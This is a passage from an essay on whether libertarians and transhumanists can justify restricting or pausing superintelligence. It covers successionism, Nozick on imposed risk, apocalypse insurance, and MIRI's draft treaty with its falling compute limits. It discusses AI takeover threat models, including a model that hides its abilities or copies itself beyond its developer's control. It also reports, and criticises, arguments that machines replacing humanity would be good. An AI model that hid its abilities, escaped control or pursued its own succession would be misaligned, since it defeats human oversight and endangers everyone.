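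Wood does not think regulation can hold back dangerous AI for ever. In an undated post on his blog, dw2, he considers requiring developers to get a licence before buying large quantities of advanced chips. This would gain time, but less and less of it as better algorithms need fewer chips and powerful chips become easier to make. The more recent *An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025) argues that publicising the dangers of AI is necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome.

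### Divisions in the movement

More, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians' email list, debated superintelligence in January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More emphasised the danger of going without advanced AI, arguing that everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI could help. Yudkowsky, who once promoted superintelligence on the list, maintained that it would kill everyone if developers built it with today's methods. Some participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for near-certainty, a middle position that Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) attributes to Sandberg. Vita-More remarked that the four were still not aligned, though they were good people who had known each other for decades.

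The debate took place at an event held by Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. Since a 2009 revision, the association's declaration has called reducing existential risks an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding.

The US Transhumanist Party has members of differing politics. The encyclopedia article *Transhumanist Party* calls it a "big tent" and lists both libertarianism and techno-progressivism among its ideologies. The party's core ideals include longer lives through science and the reduction of existential risks, but they include no rule for choosing between these goals if a pause in AI development would serve one at the expense of the other. The party has no seats in Congress or any state legislature, so its position would have little direct effect on the law.

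Techno-progressives, who want democratic governments to regulate and share out new technology, have a clearer programme. Many of them work with James Hughes at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, whose board includes Wood. In a May newsletter, IEET (2026) advertised a talk by Hughes in favour of running AI as a public utility and giving everyone a basic allowance of compute, and recommended an essay arguing that the left should bring AI under democratic control instead of fighting new data centres. Techno-progressives can therefore oppose a moratorium on data centres for reasons that no libertarian would accept, because they worry about who owns AI and most of their remedies need a bigger state.

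### Morphological freedom

More appears to have coined the term "morphological freedom" in 1993. He meant the ability to alter one's body at will through surgery, genetic engineering, nanotechnology or uploading (copying a mind into a computer). Sandberg later defended it as a right that extends self-ownership, arguing that if your body is yours, you may change it as you wish. Under this right, nobody may stop you from altering yourself or force you to do it, but nobody has to pay for it either.

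Transhumanists can object that an AI pause would restrict people's freedom to change themselves by taking away the means, even if it forbade no operation. A ban on ink would restrict the freedom of the press in the same way, even if the government censored nothing. Doctors cannot yet reverse ageing or upload a mind, and many transhumanists doubt that human researchers will manage either in time for people now alive. For them, the freedom to change oneself is therefore worth much less without advanced AI.

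The comparison with ink assumes that developing AI is safe, as making ink is. If ink factories could blow up cities, a government might close them without being hostile to newspapers. Authority over one's own body does not obviously include a right to endanger other people by training a superintelligence. Morphological freedom also protects people who want to stay as they are, and a superintelligence that killed them or changed them by force would violate it far more seriously than a pause would.

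*Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) defends human enhancement but also supports state control of superintelligence. In 2010 the bioethicist Nicholas Agar warned that radical enhancement would create beings with alien interests and too much power over everyone else. Hughes thinks the warning fits machines much better than enhanced people. A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and then a gene therapy against ageing still votes, pays taxes and loves her family. He expects enhanced people to arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, and superintelligent machines to arrive all at once, from companies that do not understand what they have built.

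Hughes's distinction is less clear when the enhancement is itself an AI, such as an implant that connects someone's brain to a powerful model. Still, a law that covered only the most capable models would not affect most medical research. Participants in the January debate raised the possibility that enhancing human brains would be safer than building a superintelligence, though Yudkowsky was sceptical.

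### AI systems as humanity's successors

A few people, often called successionists, think the replacement of humanity by machines could be a good outcome, though most people would regard it as the disaster that AI laws ought to prevent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum. Some successionists explicitly oppose harming humans. Successionists generally reason that running on chips instead of cells doesn't make a mind less valuable. If AI systems could have experiences at least as rich as ours, a future full of them might be very good, and a ban would prevent it. But nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences, and a future full of intelligent machines that felt nothing might have no value.

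The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought a person is a pattern, so a machine that preserved the pattern would preserve the person. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, until the patient woke up in a machine. People could therefore take part in the succession themselves. In *Robot* (1999) he described future machines as "ourselves in more potent form" and advised humanity to bow out once it could no longer contribute. He expected government to be involved, since he wanted taxes on automated companies to support people in the meantime.

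In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson defines a person's genes as whatever parts of them shape how they and their descendants behave. He says most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now passing that culture, including humour, friendship, law and a love of liberty, to AI systems, which will pass it on to their successors. He concludes that AIs are our descendants, even if no one ever moves into a machine, and that natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, however strange those descendants are. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

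Hanson repeats the point in *This Time Is Always Different*, a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He recommends showing AIs the indulgence that people usually show their descendants, which includes expecting them to disagree with us and to win. He thinks AIs will also inherit some respect for their ancestors, so although they might kill us, we should not expect them to. He doubts that a committee with the power to pause AI would ever end the pause.

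Natural selection explains why people love their children, but it does not determine whom they should love. People who use contraception are not making a moral mistake, even though evolution would not favour it. Hanson's definition of a descendant is also very broad, since it would make a teacher the ancestor of her pupils. One reader of Overcoming Bias asked how people would feel if a single family from a different culture were going to produce all of Earth's descendants. The reader said that, for nearly everyone, AIs would not be their descendants at all.

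Another commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that many descendants in evolution have displaced their ancestors. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that expecting something means giving it a chance of more than 50%. That is a fair use of "expect", but a 10% chance that our descendants will kill us would be a good reason for caution. A third commenter accepted that AIs will be our descendants but still favoured caution, because parents do not let children drive until they are mature enough to do it safely.

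Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and advocates advancing technology as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, based it on thermodynamics. In his view, life spreads because it is good at capturing energy and turning it into waste heat, and intelligence and markets do the same on a larger scale. He wants civilisation to follow this tendency and spread to the stars, and he has no special attachment to biology. Unlike Hanson's argument, this one does not rely on ancestry. It is weak because a physical tendency is not a reason to assist it, and transhumanists themselves spend much of their effort resisting the body's tendency to decay.

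Other accelerationists care mainly about people. The investor Marc Andreessen listed Beff Jezos among the patron saints of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he expects machines to make humans richer and healthier, not to replace them. He called deaths that faster AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His objection to a pause is closer to More's than to Verdon's.

### Consent to being replaced

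On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it. Many people understood Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity, although the sentence does not rule out humans surviving alongside them.

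The successionist Michael Druggan was blunter. In an exchange that *AI 161 Part 2* reproduces, someone told him they would prefer their child to live, and he called this selfish. He added that he would like humans and superintelligence to coexist, but that superintelligence is valuable enough to justify the risk. Even if he is right about its value, he cannot accept the risk on behalf of somebody else's child. Many people do not accept it for themselves. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed.

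Hanson could reply that no generation consents to its successors. Young people adopt new values without asking their grandparents' permission, and the old lose control of the world anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who wants human values to stay fixed for ever, and it might even justify a slow succession in which people kept their lives and property. But children ordinarily inherit the world without killing their parents, so the reply does not justify gambling with people's lives.

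Not everyone who would live under a pause has consented to it either. Someone dying of an incurable disease might gladly accept a large risk of catastrophe in return for a chance of a cure. More's argument accounts for that person's preference, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for successors. If the people now alive matter most, their replacement would be a terrible loss. If the value of all the minds that may exist over billions of years matters most, a ten-year delay would lose very little of that value, and it would be worth waiting to ensure that the successors were conscious and decent.

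Hughes wants the democratic state to decide whether and how AI with a will of its own emerges. He calls this a conservative immigration policy for machines, under which AI systems with real interests could gain legal rights as they earned people's trust. He argues that extending moral concern to new beings does not require letting them murder or subjugate those who already have it. A vote would at least give some of the people at risk a say, but an American vote would give people in India no say, and Huemer would point out that the outvoted minority had not consented either.

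## Whether exposing others to danger is itself aggression

If exposing people to danger without their consent is itself aggression, the non-aggression principle allows them to use force in response, or to have a state do it for them. People endangered by an AI company may then not need a vote to justify stopping it. Libertarians who oppose AI laws assume that such exposure is not aggression, since they treat training a model as harmless until something goes wrong.

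Libertarians face a problem whether or not they count imposing risk as aggression. If every risk imposed without consent violates rights, nobody may drive a car or fly a plane over a town, because doing so could kill a stranger who never agreed to the danger. If no risk violates rights until harm occurs, a man may load one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spin the cylinder and pull the trigger on a sleeping stranger, and nobody may punish him unless the gun fires. Hardly anyone accepts either result, so libertarians need a way to separate the risks people may impose from those they may not.

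### Nozick on risk and compensation

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* has a long chapter on this problem. Nozick pictures a boundary around each person, which others cross if they hit that person or take their car. He asks whether others must never cross it, or may do so if they compensate the person. Full compensation, in his sense, leaves the person no worse off than if the crossing had not happened.

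Nozick rejects a general permission to cross people's boundaries and pay compensation, partly because it would cause fear. If someone told you he might break your arm next month and would give you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid, even if $2,000 would make up for a broken arm. Under a rule that allowed such attacks, many people who were never attacked would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them. A payment that only just covers the injury is also unfair, because you could have negotiated for more. And some injuries may be impossible to compensate. But Nozick does not want to punish every crossing either, since people would then fear being punished for accidents.

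Risks are harder to judge because most never lead to a boundary crossing. Nozick considers a rule under which an act violates your rights if its expected harm (the probability of the harm times its size) reaches a fixed value. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates your rights, so the fixed value could not be more than a penny. If your life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing you has an expected harm of one penny, so the rule would forbid nearly everything. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to decide which risks are too high.

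He describes three ways to treat a risky act:

1. Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm follows.
2. Allow it, provided that the person pays anyone who is actually harmed.
3. Allow it, provided that the person pays everyone exposed to the risk.

Nozick thinks paying everyone exposed to a risk is the fairest arrangement, but working out and delivering the payments would be enormously expensive. Paying only the victims is much cheaper, but victims who die cannot collect. Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to any payment due after their death to a company that buys many such rights, and so be paid while alive. This might work for the risks from an ordinary factory, but not for the risk of human extinction, because no company would buy a claim that nobody would survive to collect.

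Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Each driver, for example, accepts danger from other drivers in exchange for being allowed to drive. This explains well why driving is allowed, but it doesn't extend easily to superintelligence, because a few companies would create that danger and hardly anyone else exposes them to anything similar in return.

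Some people cannot pay for the harm they might do. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anybody. Nozick argues that others may forbid him to drive but must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is a normal part of life. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who wants to use an especially dangerous process but has other profitable ways to work. A company that could sell weaker models instead of training a superintelligence looks more like the manufacturer than the epileptic, so on Nozick's account a state could stop it without compensation.

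### Attempts to draw the line

The philosopher Peter Railton turned Nozick's difficulty into an objection to the whole approach. *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (Railton 1985) argues that Lockean rights are too strict about pollution and may be too lax about risks that never turn into damage. Applied to AI, this has the odd result that a data centre violates your property rights if its generators drop a little soot on your washing, but running a model there that might kill you violates no right unless it does kill you.

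Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, illustrates this strictness with an imaginary pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories. Its only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If you own your skin, the polluters need your permission. On the traditional view, the right is equally strong however small the harm, so justifying one itch takes as much social good as justifying the taking of your spare kidney. Because so many people would itch, much of the world's industry would have to close.

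In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel recommends that the strength of people's protection against a harm depend on how serious the harm is. People could then drive and fly, nobody could take their kidneys, and they would have a strong claim against anyone who might kill them all. But a libertarian who accepts this gives up a lot, because if a good enough purpose can justify a small infringement, it might justify a small tax, or a limit on what a company does with its own chips.

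Stricter libertarians refuse to treat risk as aggression. Rothbard objected that once Nozick allows force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, defends Rothbard by separating acts that begin an attack from acts that only make one more likely. An armed robber who forces his way into your home has begun an attack, even if his gun turns out to be empty. Known robbers who meet for pizza have not begun one, although their meeting may make a robbery more likely. Warren also objects that Nozick allows force when people merely lack information about a risk. Many supporters of AI restrictions want force allowed in such cases, because they think nobody knows enough about superintelligence to build it.

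By Warren's test, training a model is not an attack. But he concedes in a footnote that the test does not obviously justify laws against drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. This gap is serious because training a frontier model is much more like a dangerous experiment than a meeting of robbers. He also notes that natural-rights theorists disagree about an exception for imminent catastrophe, and he thinks it would be permissible to kill a mad scientist to save the world.

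Saner (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, published in the libertarian Cato Institute's journal, tried to settle the matter with numbers. Saner thought that making people pay for damage afterwards was not enough, because some could not pay and because money does not make up for death. But forbidding every risk would require a pilot to get the consent of everyone living under the flight path. He proposed these limits on the yearly chance of death or serious injury that one person may impose on another:

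| Yearly risk | Remedy |
|---|---|
| About 1 in 100,000 or more | The person at risk can have the activity stopped |
| Around 1 in a million | The two sides compromise, perhaps with payment in advance |
| 1 in 10 million or less | None |

In one of Saner's cases, a tall building has no special protection against earthquakes. An engineer estimates that the yearly chance of it crushing the house next door is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the neighbour can object. A neighbour who fears sparks from a barbecue cannot object if the yearly chance of serious burns is below 1 in 100 million.

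Recent forecasts put AI above Saner's upper limit. Even in the 2026 panel's slow scenario, the median forecast of a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 gives the average person at least a 0.2% chance of being killed, or about 2.7 in 100,000 a year. However, that figure covers all developers together. If ten companies contributed equally, each would impose about 0.27 in 100,000, which falls in the range where Saner wants a compromise. He also wants limits to depend on objective events, and a forecaster's opinion about superintelligence is much less objective than an engineer's estimate for a building.

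### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky warning against superintelligence, argues that libertarians can oppose reckless AI development without making an exception to their principles. He begins with a neighbour whose factory covers your garden in lead dust. Many libertarians would make the neighbour pay for the damage, which gives him a reason to use another metal or contain the dust. Economists call this internalising an externality, meaning that whoever imposes a cost on others has to pay it.

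Insurance can help when someone causes more damage than they can pay for. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage ten times greater than their wealth, they can pool their money in advance to cover the unlucky one. Someone who takes such a risk uninsured keeps any gains but leaves any losses to others. Soares regards this as a kind of theft, even though the victims only might lose their property or lives. A society that punishes theft should therefore also stop people from imposing risks they cannot pay for.

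Ordinary insurance does not work against extinction. An insurer could sell a policy for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wants AI companies to pay people in advance for being allowed to endanger them. This "apocalypse insurance" is closer to a fee than to insurance, and amounts to Nozick's option of paying everyone exposed to a risk. Companies that could not afford the payments would have to stop the dangerous work.

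The scheme does not necessarily need a state. Soares imagines people refusing to trade with any company that has not paid, as they might with a thief. But he does not expect this to happen, and as a last resort he supports a worldwide shutdown enforced by states. He tries to show why a libertarian could think AI companies are doing wrong, which is a separate question from whether states should be the ones to stop them.

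### How large the premium would be

One of Soares's readers made a rough calculation, valuing the world at 20 years of its economic output, or $2,000 trillion at about $100 trillion a year. Superforecasters in an earlier tournament had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Multiplying the two gives $7.6 trillion, or about $99 billion a year over 77 years. That is more than Anthropic raised on the stock market in November 2026, although all AI companies would share the cost.

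The premium rises in proportion to the estimated risk. At 5%, a median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the premium is $1.3 trillion a year.

Valuing the world by its output also puts a low price on people. With 8 billion people alive, $2,000 trillion is only $250,000 each, whereas American regulators use more than $10 million per life when they assess safety rules. The two methods give very different premiums:

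| Chance of extinction by 2100 | World valued at 20 years' output | Each life valued at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $99 billion a year | $3.9 trillion a year |
| 5% | $1.3 trillion a year | $52 trillion a year |

The American figure is too high for most countries, since poorer people usually accept less money for a given risk. But even a tenth of it would make the premium about four times the one originally calculated. None of these calculations includes the value of future generations, which Soares would like to count.

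Equal instalments are also a problem because if AI killed everyone ten years after the payments began, the companies would have paid only 13% of the premium. To follow Soares's rule of paying in advance, they would have to pay much more in the years when the danger was greatest. The same calculation would also apply to people outside the AI industry. Anyone whose actions had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, and nobody could reliably measure a chance that small.

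### Objections to the premium

No one knows the true probability to put into the calculation. Insurers can price car accidents because they have data on millions of them, but there is no such data on superintelligence. If a probability is a person's degree of confidence, two reasonable people can assign different probabilities to the same event. The premium at 5% is 13 times the premium at 0.38%, so whoever chose the estimate would largely decide which companies could stay in business.

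The official who set the premium would have a lot of power. One of Soares's critics supports free markets partly because governments tend to expand their powers, and so wants the law to punish only a short, clear list of harms. Companies would pay the premium because an official expected harm, and an official who disliked an industry could claim to expect a lot. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might reduce the official's discretion. But an ordinary prediction market cannot price extinction well, since nobody who correctly bet on it would be alive to collect.

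Other critics fear that anyone could invent an externality. For example, religious rulers might forbid gay relationships by claiming that God will punish the whole city for them. Defenders of the premium reply that courts can demand evidence that an act really causes the harm, and that disputing whether a danger exists is different from admitting it and refusing to pay. AI companies are less able to dispute the danger than gay couples are, because the heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

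A company could also argue that it has already paid its premium by promising to share future wealth. Suppose OpenAI promised to keep 10% of everything a superintelligence might produce and give humanity the rest. It could cover its premium by raising humanity's share to 91%, which might be worth far more than $99 billion a year. But the danger would be as great as before, because only a promise about hypothetical wealth would have changed. If such promises didn't count, however, the premium might stop a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of creating a near-perfect world. Soares would let companies borrow against some of the value they expect to create, but he admits the details are difficult.

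People might also refuse any price. One critic said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but not for any amount if he already had $50 million. If everyone at risk has to agree, requiring the premium amounts to a ban, because a single refusal is enough to stop AI development. If a court sets the price instead, the company can endanger people who have said no. Some libertarians already make this complaint about Nozick. Warren reports that the legal scholar Randy Barnett argued that paying for a violation does not make it permissible, because only consent does.

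The premium would also miss some outcomes people fear. AI systems might gradually take all the jobs and outbid humans for land and energy, without using force or fraud. A strict libertarian would have to call this fair competition, even if humans ended up with nothing. Secure property rights might help, since people could live on rent or shares in AI companies. But a very persuasive AI might talk many of them into selling.

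### Stopping a neighbour before he acts

Most libertarians agree that you need not wait for an attacker to hurt you before you use force against him. Suppose your neighbour Bob hates you. You see a package labelled strychnine arrive at his house, and then find a diary in which he plans when to put the poison in your food. You may use force to stop him before he reaches your kitchen, though it would be wiser to show the evidence to a court first. The force is justified because a reasonable person who knew what you know would be almost certain that Bob was about to kill you.

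An AI developer, unlike Bob in the poisoning case, does not want to kill anyone, but you can be entitled to stop someone who means no harm. Suppose Bob is stacking dynamite against your wall because he thinks it looks good, or breeding drug-resistant bacteria at home for research, and he trusts his precautions much more than you do. You would still be entitled to stop him if a reasonable person would expect a serious accident. Bob's hatred mattered in the poisoning case mainly as evidence of what he would do, and with dynamite there can be enough evidence without any hatred.

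*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* makes the role of intent more precise with a formula. Let H be the harm that someone is about to do and r their responsibility for it, which is zero if they are not responsible at all. The punishment they deserve is r × H. The most force you may use in self-defence is f(H) + r × H, where f(H) grows with the harm and is at least as large as H. Since f(H) does not depend on responsibility, you may defend yourself even against someone wholly innocent. But you may never use more force than you need. A developer's good intentions would therefore be a reason against a long prison sentence, but not against an order to switch off the machines. Even well-meaning developers have some responsibility for a danger they know about.

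Nozick cares more about whether the harm depends on another wrong decision. He imagines a country about to use an experimental device that will either conquer its neighbour or do nothing. He permits the neighbour to attack first, and in a similar case he permits this when the chance of disaster is only 2.5%. But he would not permit it to attack a country that is merely building up its army, even if the chance of a later war is just as high. The army does no harm unless its leaders go on to decide to invade, whereas the device can do harm without any further decision once its countdown begins.

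Buying chips is like building up an army, because the company can still use the chips safely. Starting a system that might escape human control is more like starting a countdown. The harm might still depend on a choice by the AI, and Nozick did not consider machines that make choices. But he asks whether the process leading to harm is already "out of that person's hands", and an escaped AI would be out of its developer's hands.

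This distinction supports restricting the training of dangerous systems more than restricting who may own chips. However, Nozick also mentions a stricter rule, which permits force only at the last clear point where someone could still reverse the wrong decision. That point is easy to see in a countdown but harder to identify with AI. A developer can normally switch off a model after training it, which is a reason to wait, but it might already be too late to stop a model that had hidden its abilities or copied itself elsewhere.

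Bob's experiment also suggests an argument for inspections. If he explains his precautions and lets outsiders check them, a reasonable neighbour may have no grounds to stop him. If he refuses every inspection, his refusal is some evidence that the experiment is unsafe. He may have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting valuable equipment, but supervised visits could address many of these concerns. A libertarian could use the same reasoning to defend compulsory testing of AI, which the strict argument from property rights forbids.

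### What evidence each premise requires

Libertarians can therefore support restrictions on AI from several premises, but each requires different evidence:

| When force is justified | Evidence needed to restrict AI |
|---|---|
| Only against an attack that has begun | A system is attacking people, or someone is using it to attack them |
| Also to prevent an imminent catastrophe | A particular project is likely to cause a disaster soon |
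| Also against dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision | A system has a high enough chance of escaping control and doing serious harm |
| Also against risks above a fixed limit | An objective estimate shows that the project exceeds the limit |
| Also against risks that nobody has paid for | The danger is real, and the company has not paid a price that people accept |

People who allow force only against an attack that has begun have to reject any advance ban on superintelligence. They could let the police shut down a system that was breaking into a hospital's computers, but by then it might be too late. The exception for catastrophe would allow earlier action, but it requires evidence that a disaster is close, and experts currently disagree widely about whether one is.

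The Hugging Face breach is most useful to someone who accepts Nozick's distinction, because it is evidence that a system can do harm without its developer deciding to attack anyone. It does not show how likely such a system is to kill people, and Nozick never said how high that probability must be. Testing the most capable models could provide some evidence of the probability and would restrict developers far less than a ban. A libertarian who accepts Nozick's distinction or a fixed limit on risk therefore has a better case today for compulsory testing than for banning superintelligence.

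## Whether enforcement would create a more dangerous state

Several opponents of a long pause think its enforcers would end up more dangerous than AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads, and training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year.
2. A lasting ban must therefore reach smaller and smaller computers, and more and more people.
3. To reach them, governments would have to watch ordinary people closely and hold police powers that work in every country.
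4. Officials abuse such powers, and the public finds it hard to take them back.
5. A lasting ban would therefore probably do more harm than it prevented.

Robin Hanson defends most of these steps in *ai pause regs look risky*, a post from 2026. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, so more companies and countries can afford powerful AI each year. A regulator who now needs to watch a few firms in the United States and China would soon have to watch many more, and to supervise other computers as well as specialised chips. Hanson also sees no natural line between AI and other software. Since agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology doesn't change, he thinks an AI regulator could end up supervising most software and hardware.

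A regulator could instead cover only the most powerful current systems and drop the rules for each model as stronger ones overtake it. Hanson thinks this might make sense if stronger AIs could restrain weaker ones. But if the rules held the strongest systems back, other developers would keep catching up, and the number of regulated firms would grow anyway. Many countries would soon have to obey the rules, which he thinks would in effect require a world government. Existing global regulators can mostly only scold or nudge.

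Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, made a similar argument in 2023 about an indefinite pause. He compared enforcing one to fighting tax havens. Most governments want a high minimum tax on capital, but they have never managed to stop small countries from undercutting them, because a tax haven earns so much from the money it attracts. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

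Hanson and Barnett both weigh the harm of enforcement against the harm it would prevent. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify a damaging remedy, and Barnett said a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. They oppose a long pause partly because they think such a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher can accept every fact they cite and still support the pause.

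### What the draft treaty would require

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines the draft treaty's fifteen articles, and the full text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition of states under these main rules:

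- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.
- Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them at a declared site. Countries have 120 days to arrange this.
- Inspectors watch the sites, with the help of cameras and measurements of power use. Owners must switch off chips if inspectors cannot verify what they are doing.
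- Countries prohibit research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also restrict work on better AI chips.
- A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand from the coalition's council, up to 20 times a year.
- Against those who defy the ban, members begin with diplomacy and sanctions and may go on to other means of disrupting the project.

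At first the treaty would leave most people alone. Anyone could still use existing models, hobbyists could train small ones, and companies could develop AI for particular purposes such as diagnosing disease. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a supervised site and use them remotely. But the limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025.

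Several clauses would still alarm a libertarian. Officials would presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That presumption would apply even to a student trying to make a better translation program. The head of the treaty's technical body could also tighten a limit immediately for security reasons, and the change would stay in force for thirty days before it needed the council's approval.

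The research rules go furthest. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, and officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under it, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the question again, and Judge Fletcher's reasons for protecting source code would apply to much of what researchers write.

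The draft sets up no army, leaves countries to gather their own intelligence, and lets the United States and China each veto any decision, so it does not create a world government in the ordinary sense. But people everywhere, including Brazilians and others with no vote in either country, would live under limits that those two governments could change by agreement between themselves.

Yudkowsky is blunter than the draft about the use of force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he imagines that North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He wants the great powers to threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons, and to carry out the threat if diplomacy fails. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk. He wants the threat stated plainly because misunderstood threats have started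 wars. On one view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness.

A clear threat would probably deter better than a vague one, but carrying it out may not end the danger. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and secret weapons programme. A country that lost a data centre would struggle to replace the chips if chipmakers obeyed the treaty, but its researchers would still know how to use them.

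### How fast the limits would have to fall

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every H months. In five years it halves 60/H times, so a legal limit initially set at the amount needed would have to fall by a factor of 2^(60/H) to keep blocking that ability.

Estimates of H vary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews several and gives 8.4 months for language models, from a study of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. More recent progress may be faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that the efficiency of modern models improves about sixfold a year, which makes H about 4.6 months. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. (He works at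 MIRI and is a different person from Matthew Barnett.)

| Estimate | H in months | Fall in the limit over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Language models to 2023, slow end of the interval | 14.3 | 18-fold |
| Language models to 2023, central estimate | 8.4 | 140-fold |
| Modern models, 2025 estimate | 4.6 | 7,800-fold |
| Language models to 2023, fast end of the interval | 4.5 | 10,000-fold |
| Highest rate in Peter Barnett's range | 2.0 | 780-million-fold |

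On the central estimate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 7 × 10²¹ in five years, which is less than the draft treaty now allows without permission. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is one reason they leave groups of that size unsupervised. After five years of progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about five days. To keep the time at two years, governments would have to supervise anyone with more than a ninth of an H100, and some gaming graphics cards are already more powerful than that. On the newer estimate, the limits would have to tighten this much in under three years.

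Hardware also gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the cost of training an equally capable model falls by another factor of four in five years, for a combined factor of about 565. In 2023 Matthew Barnett put the price of 10²⁴ operations at around $1 million. At these rates, training an equally capable model five years later would cost less than $2,000.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability may fall more slowly under a real ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 could come from two changes that help large models much more than small ones: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If efficiency gains depend on growing compute, a law that stopped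 that growth would slow them too. The finding relies on extrapolation, but it weakens any forecast that extends the old trend to small computers.

A government could also set the limit well below the dangerous level. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today, a limit of 10²⁴ leaves a thousandfold margin, which would last about seven years at the central estimate and just under four at the newer one. That margin is a good reason to set a limit that looks absurdly low, although it only postpones the problem.

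Scher and colleagues largely concede the point about home computers. If efficiency keeps improving, they write, ordinary machines will eventually become dangerous, it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and doing so would be morally undesirable. They therefore want to restrict research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. A modest agency could keep in touch with 5,000 people, but about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. A single discovery can also matter a great deal, since the transformer alone was worth roughly two years of ordinary progress. The treaty would therefore protect most computer owners' privacy by taking away many researchers' freedom, and it would fail if enough research continued in secret.

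Peter Barnett accepts much of what Hanson says about falling costs and concludes that governments should act sooner. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to watch every machine able to run it, and they could never be sure that no copies remained. An early ban could be much less intrusive because it would only have to cover training.

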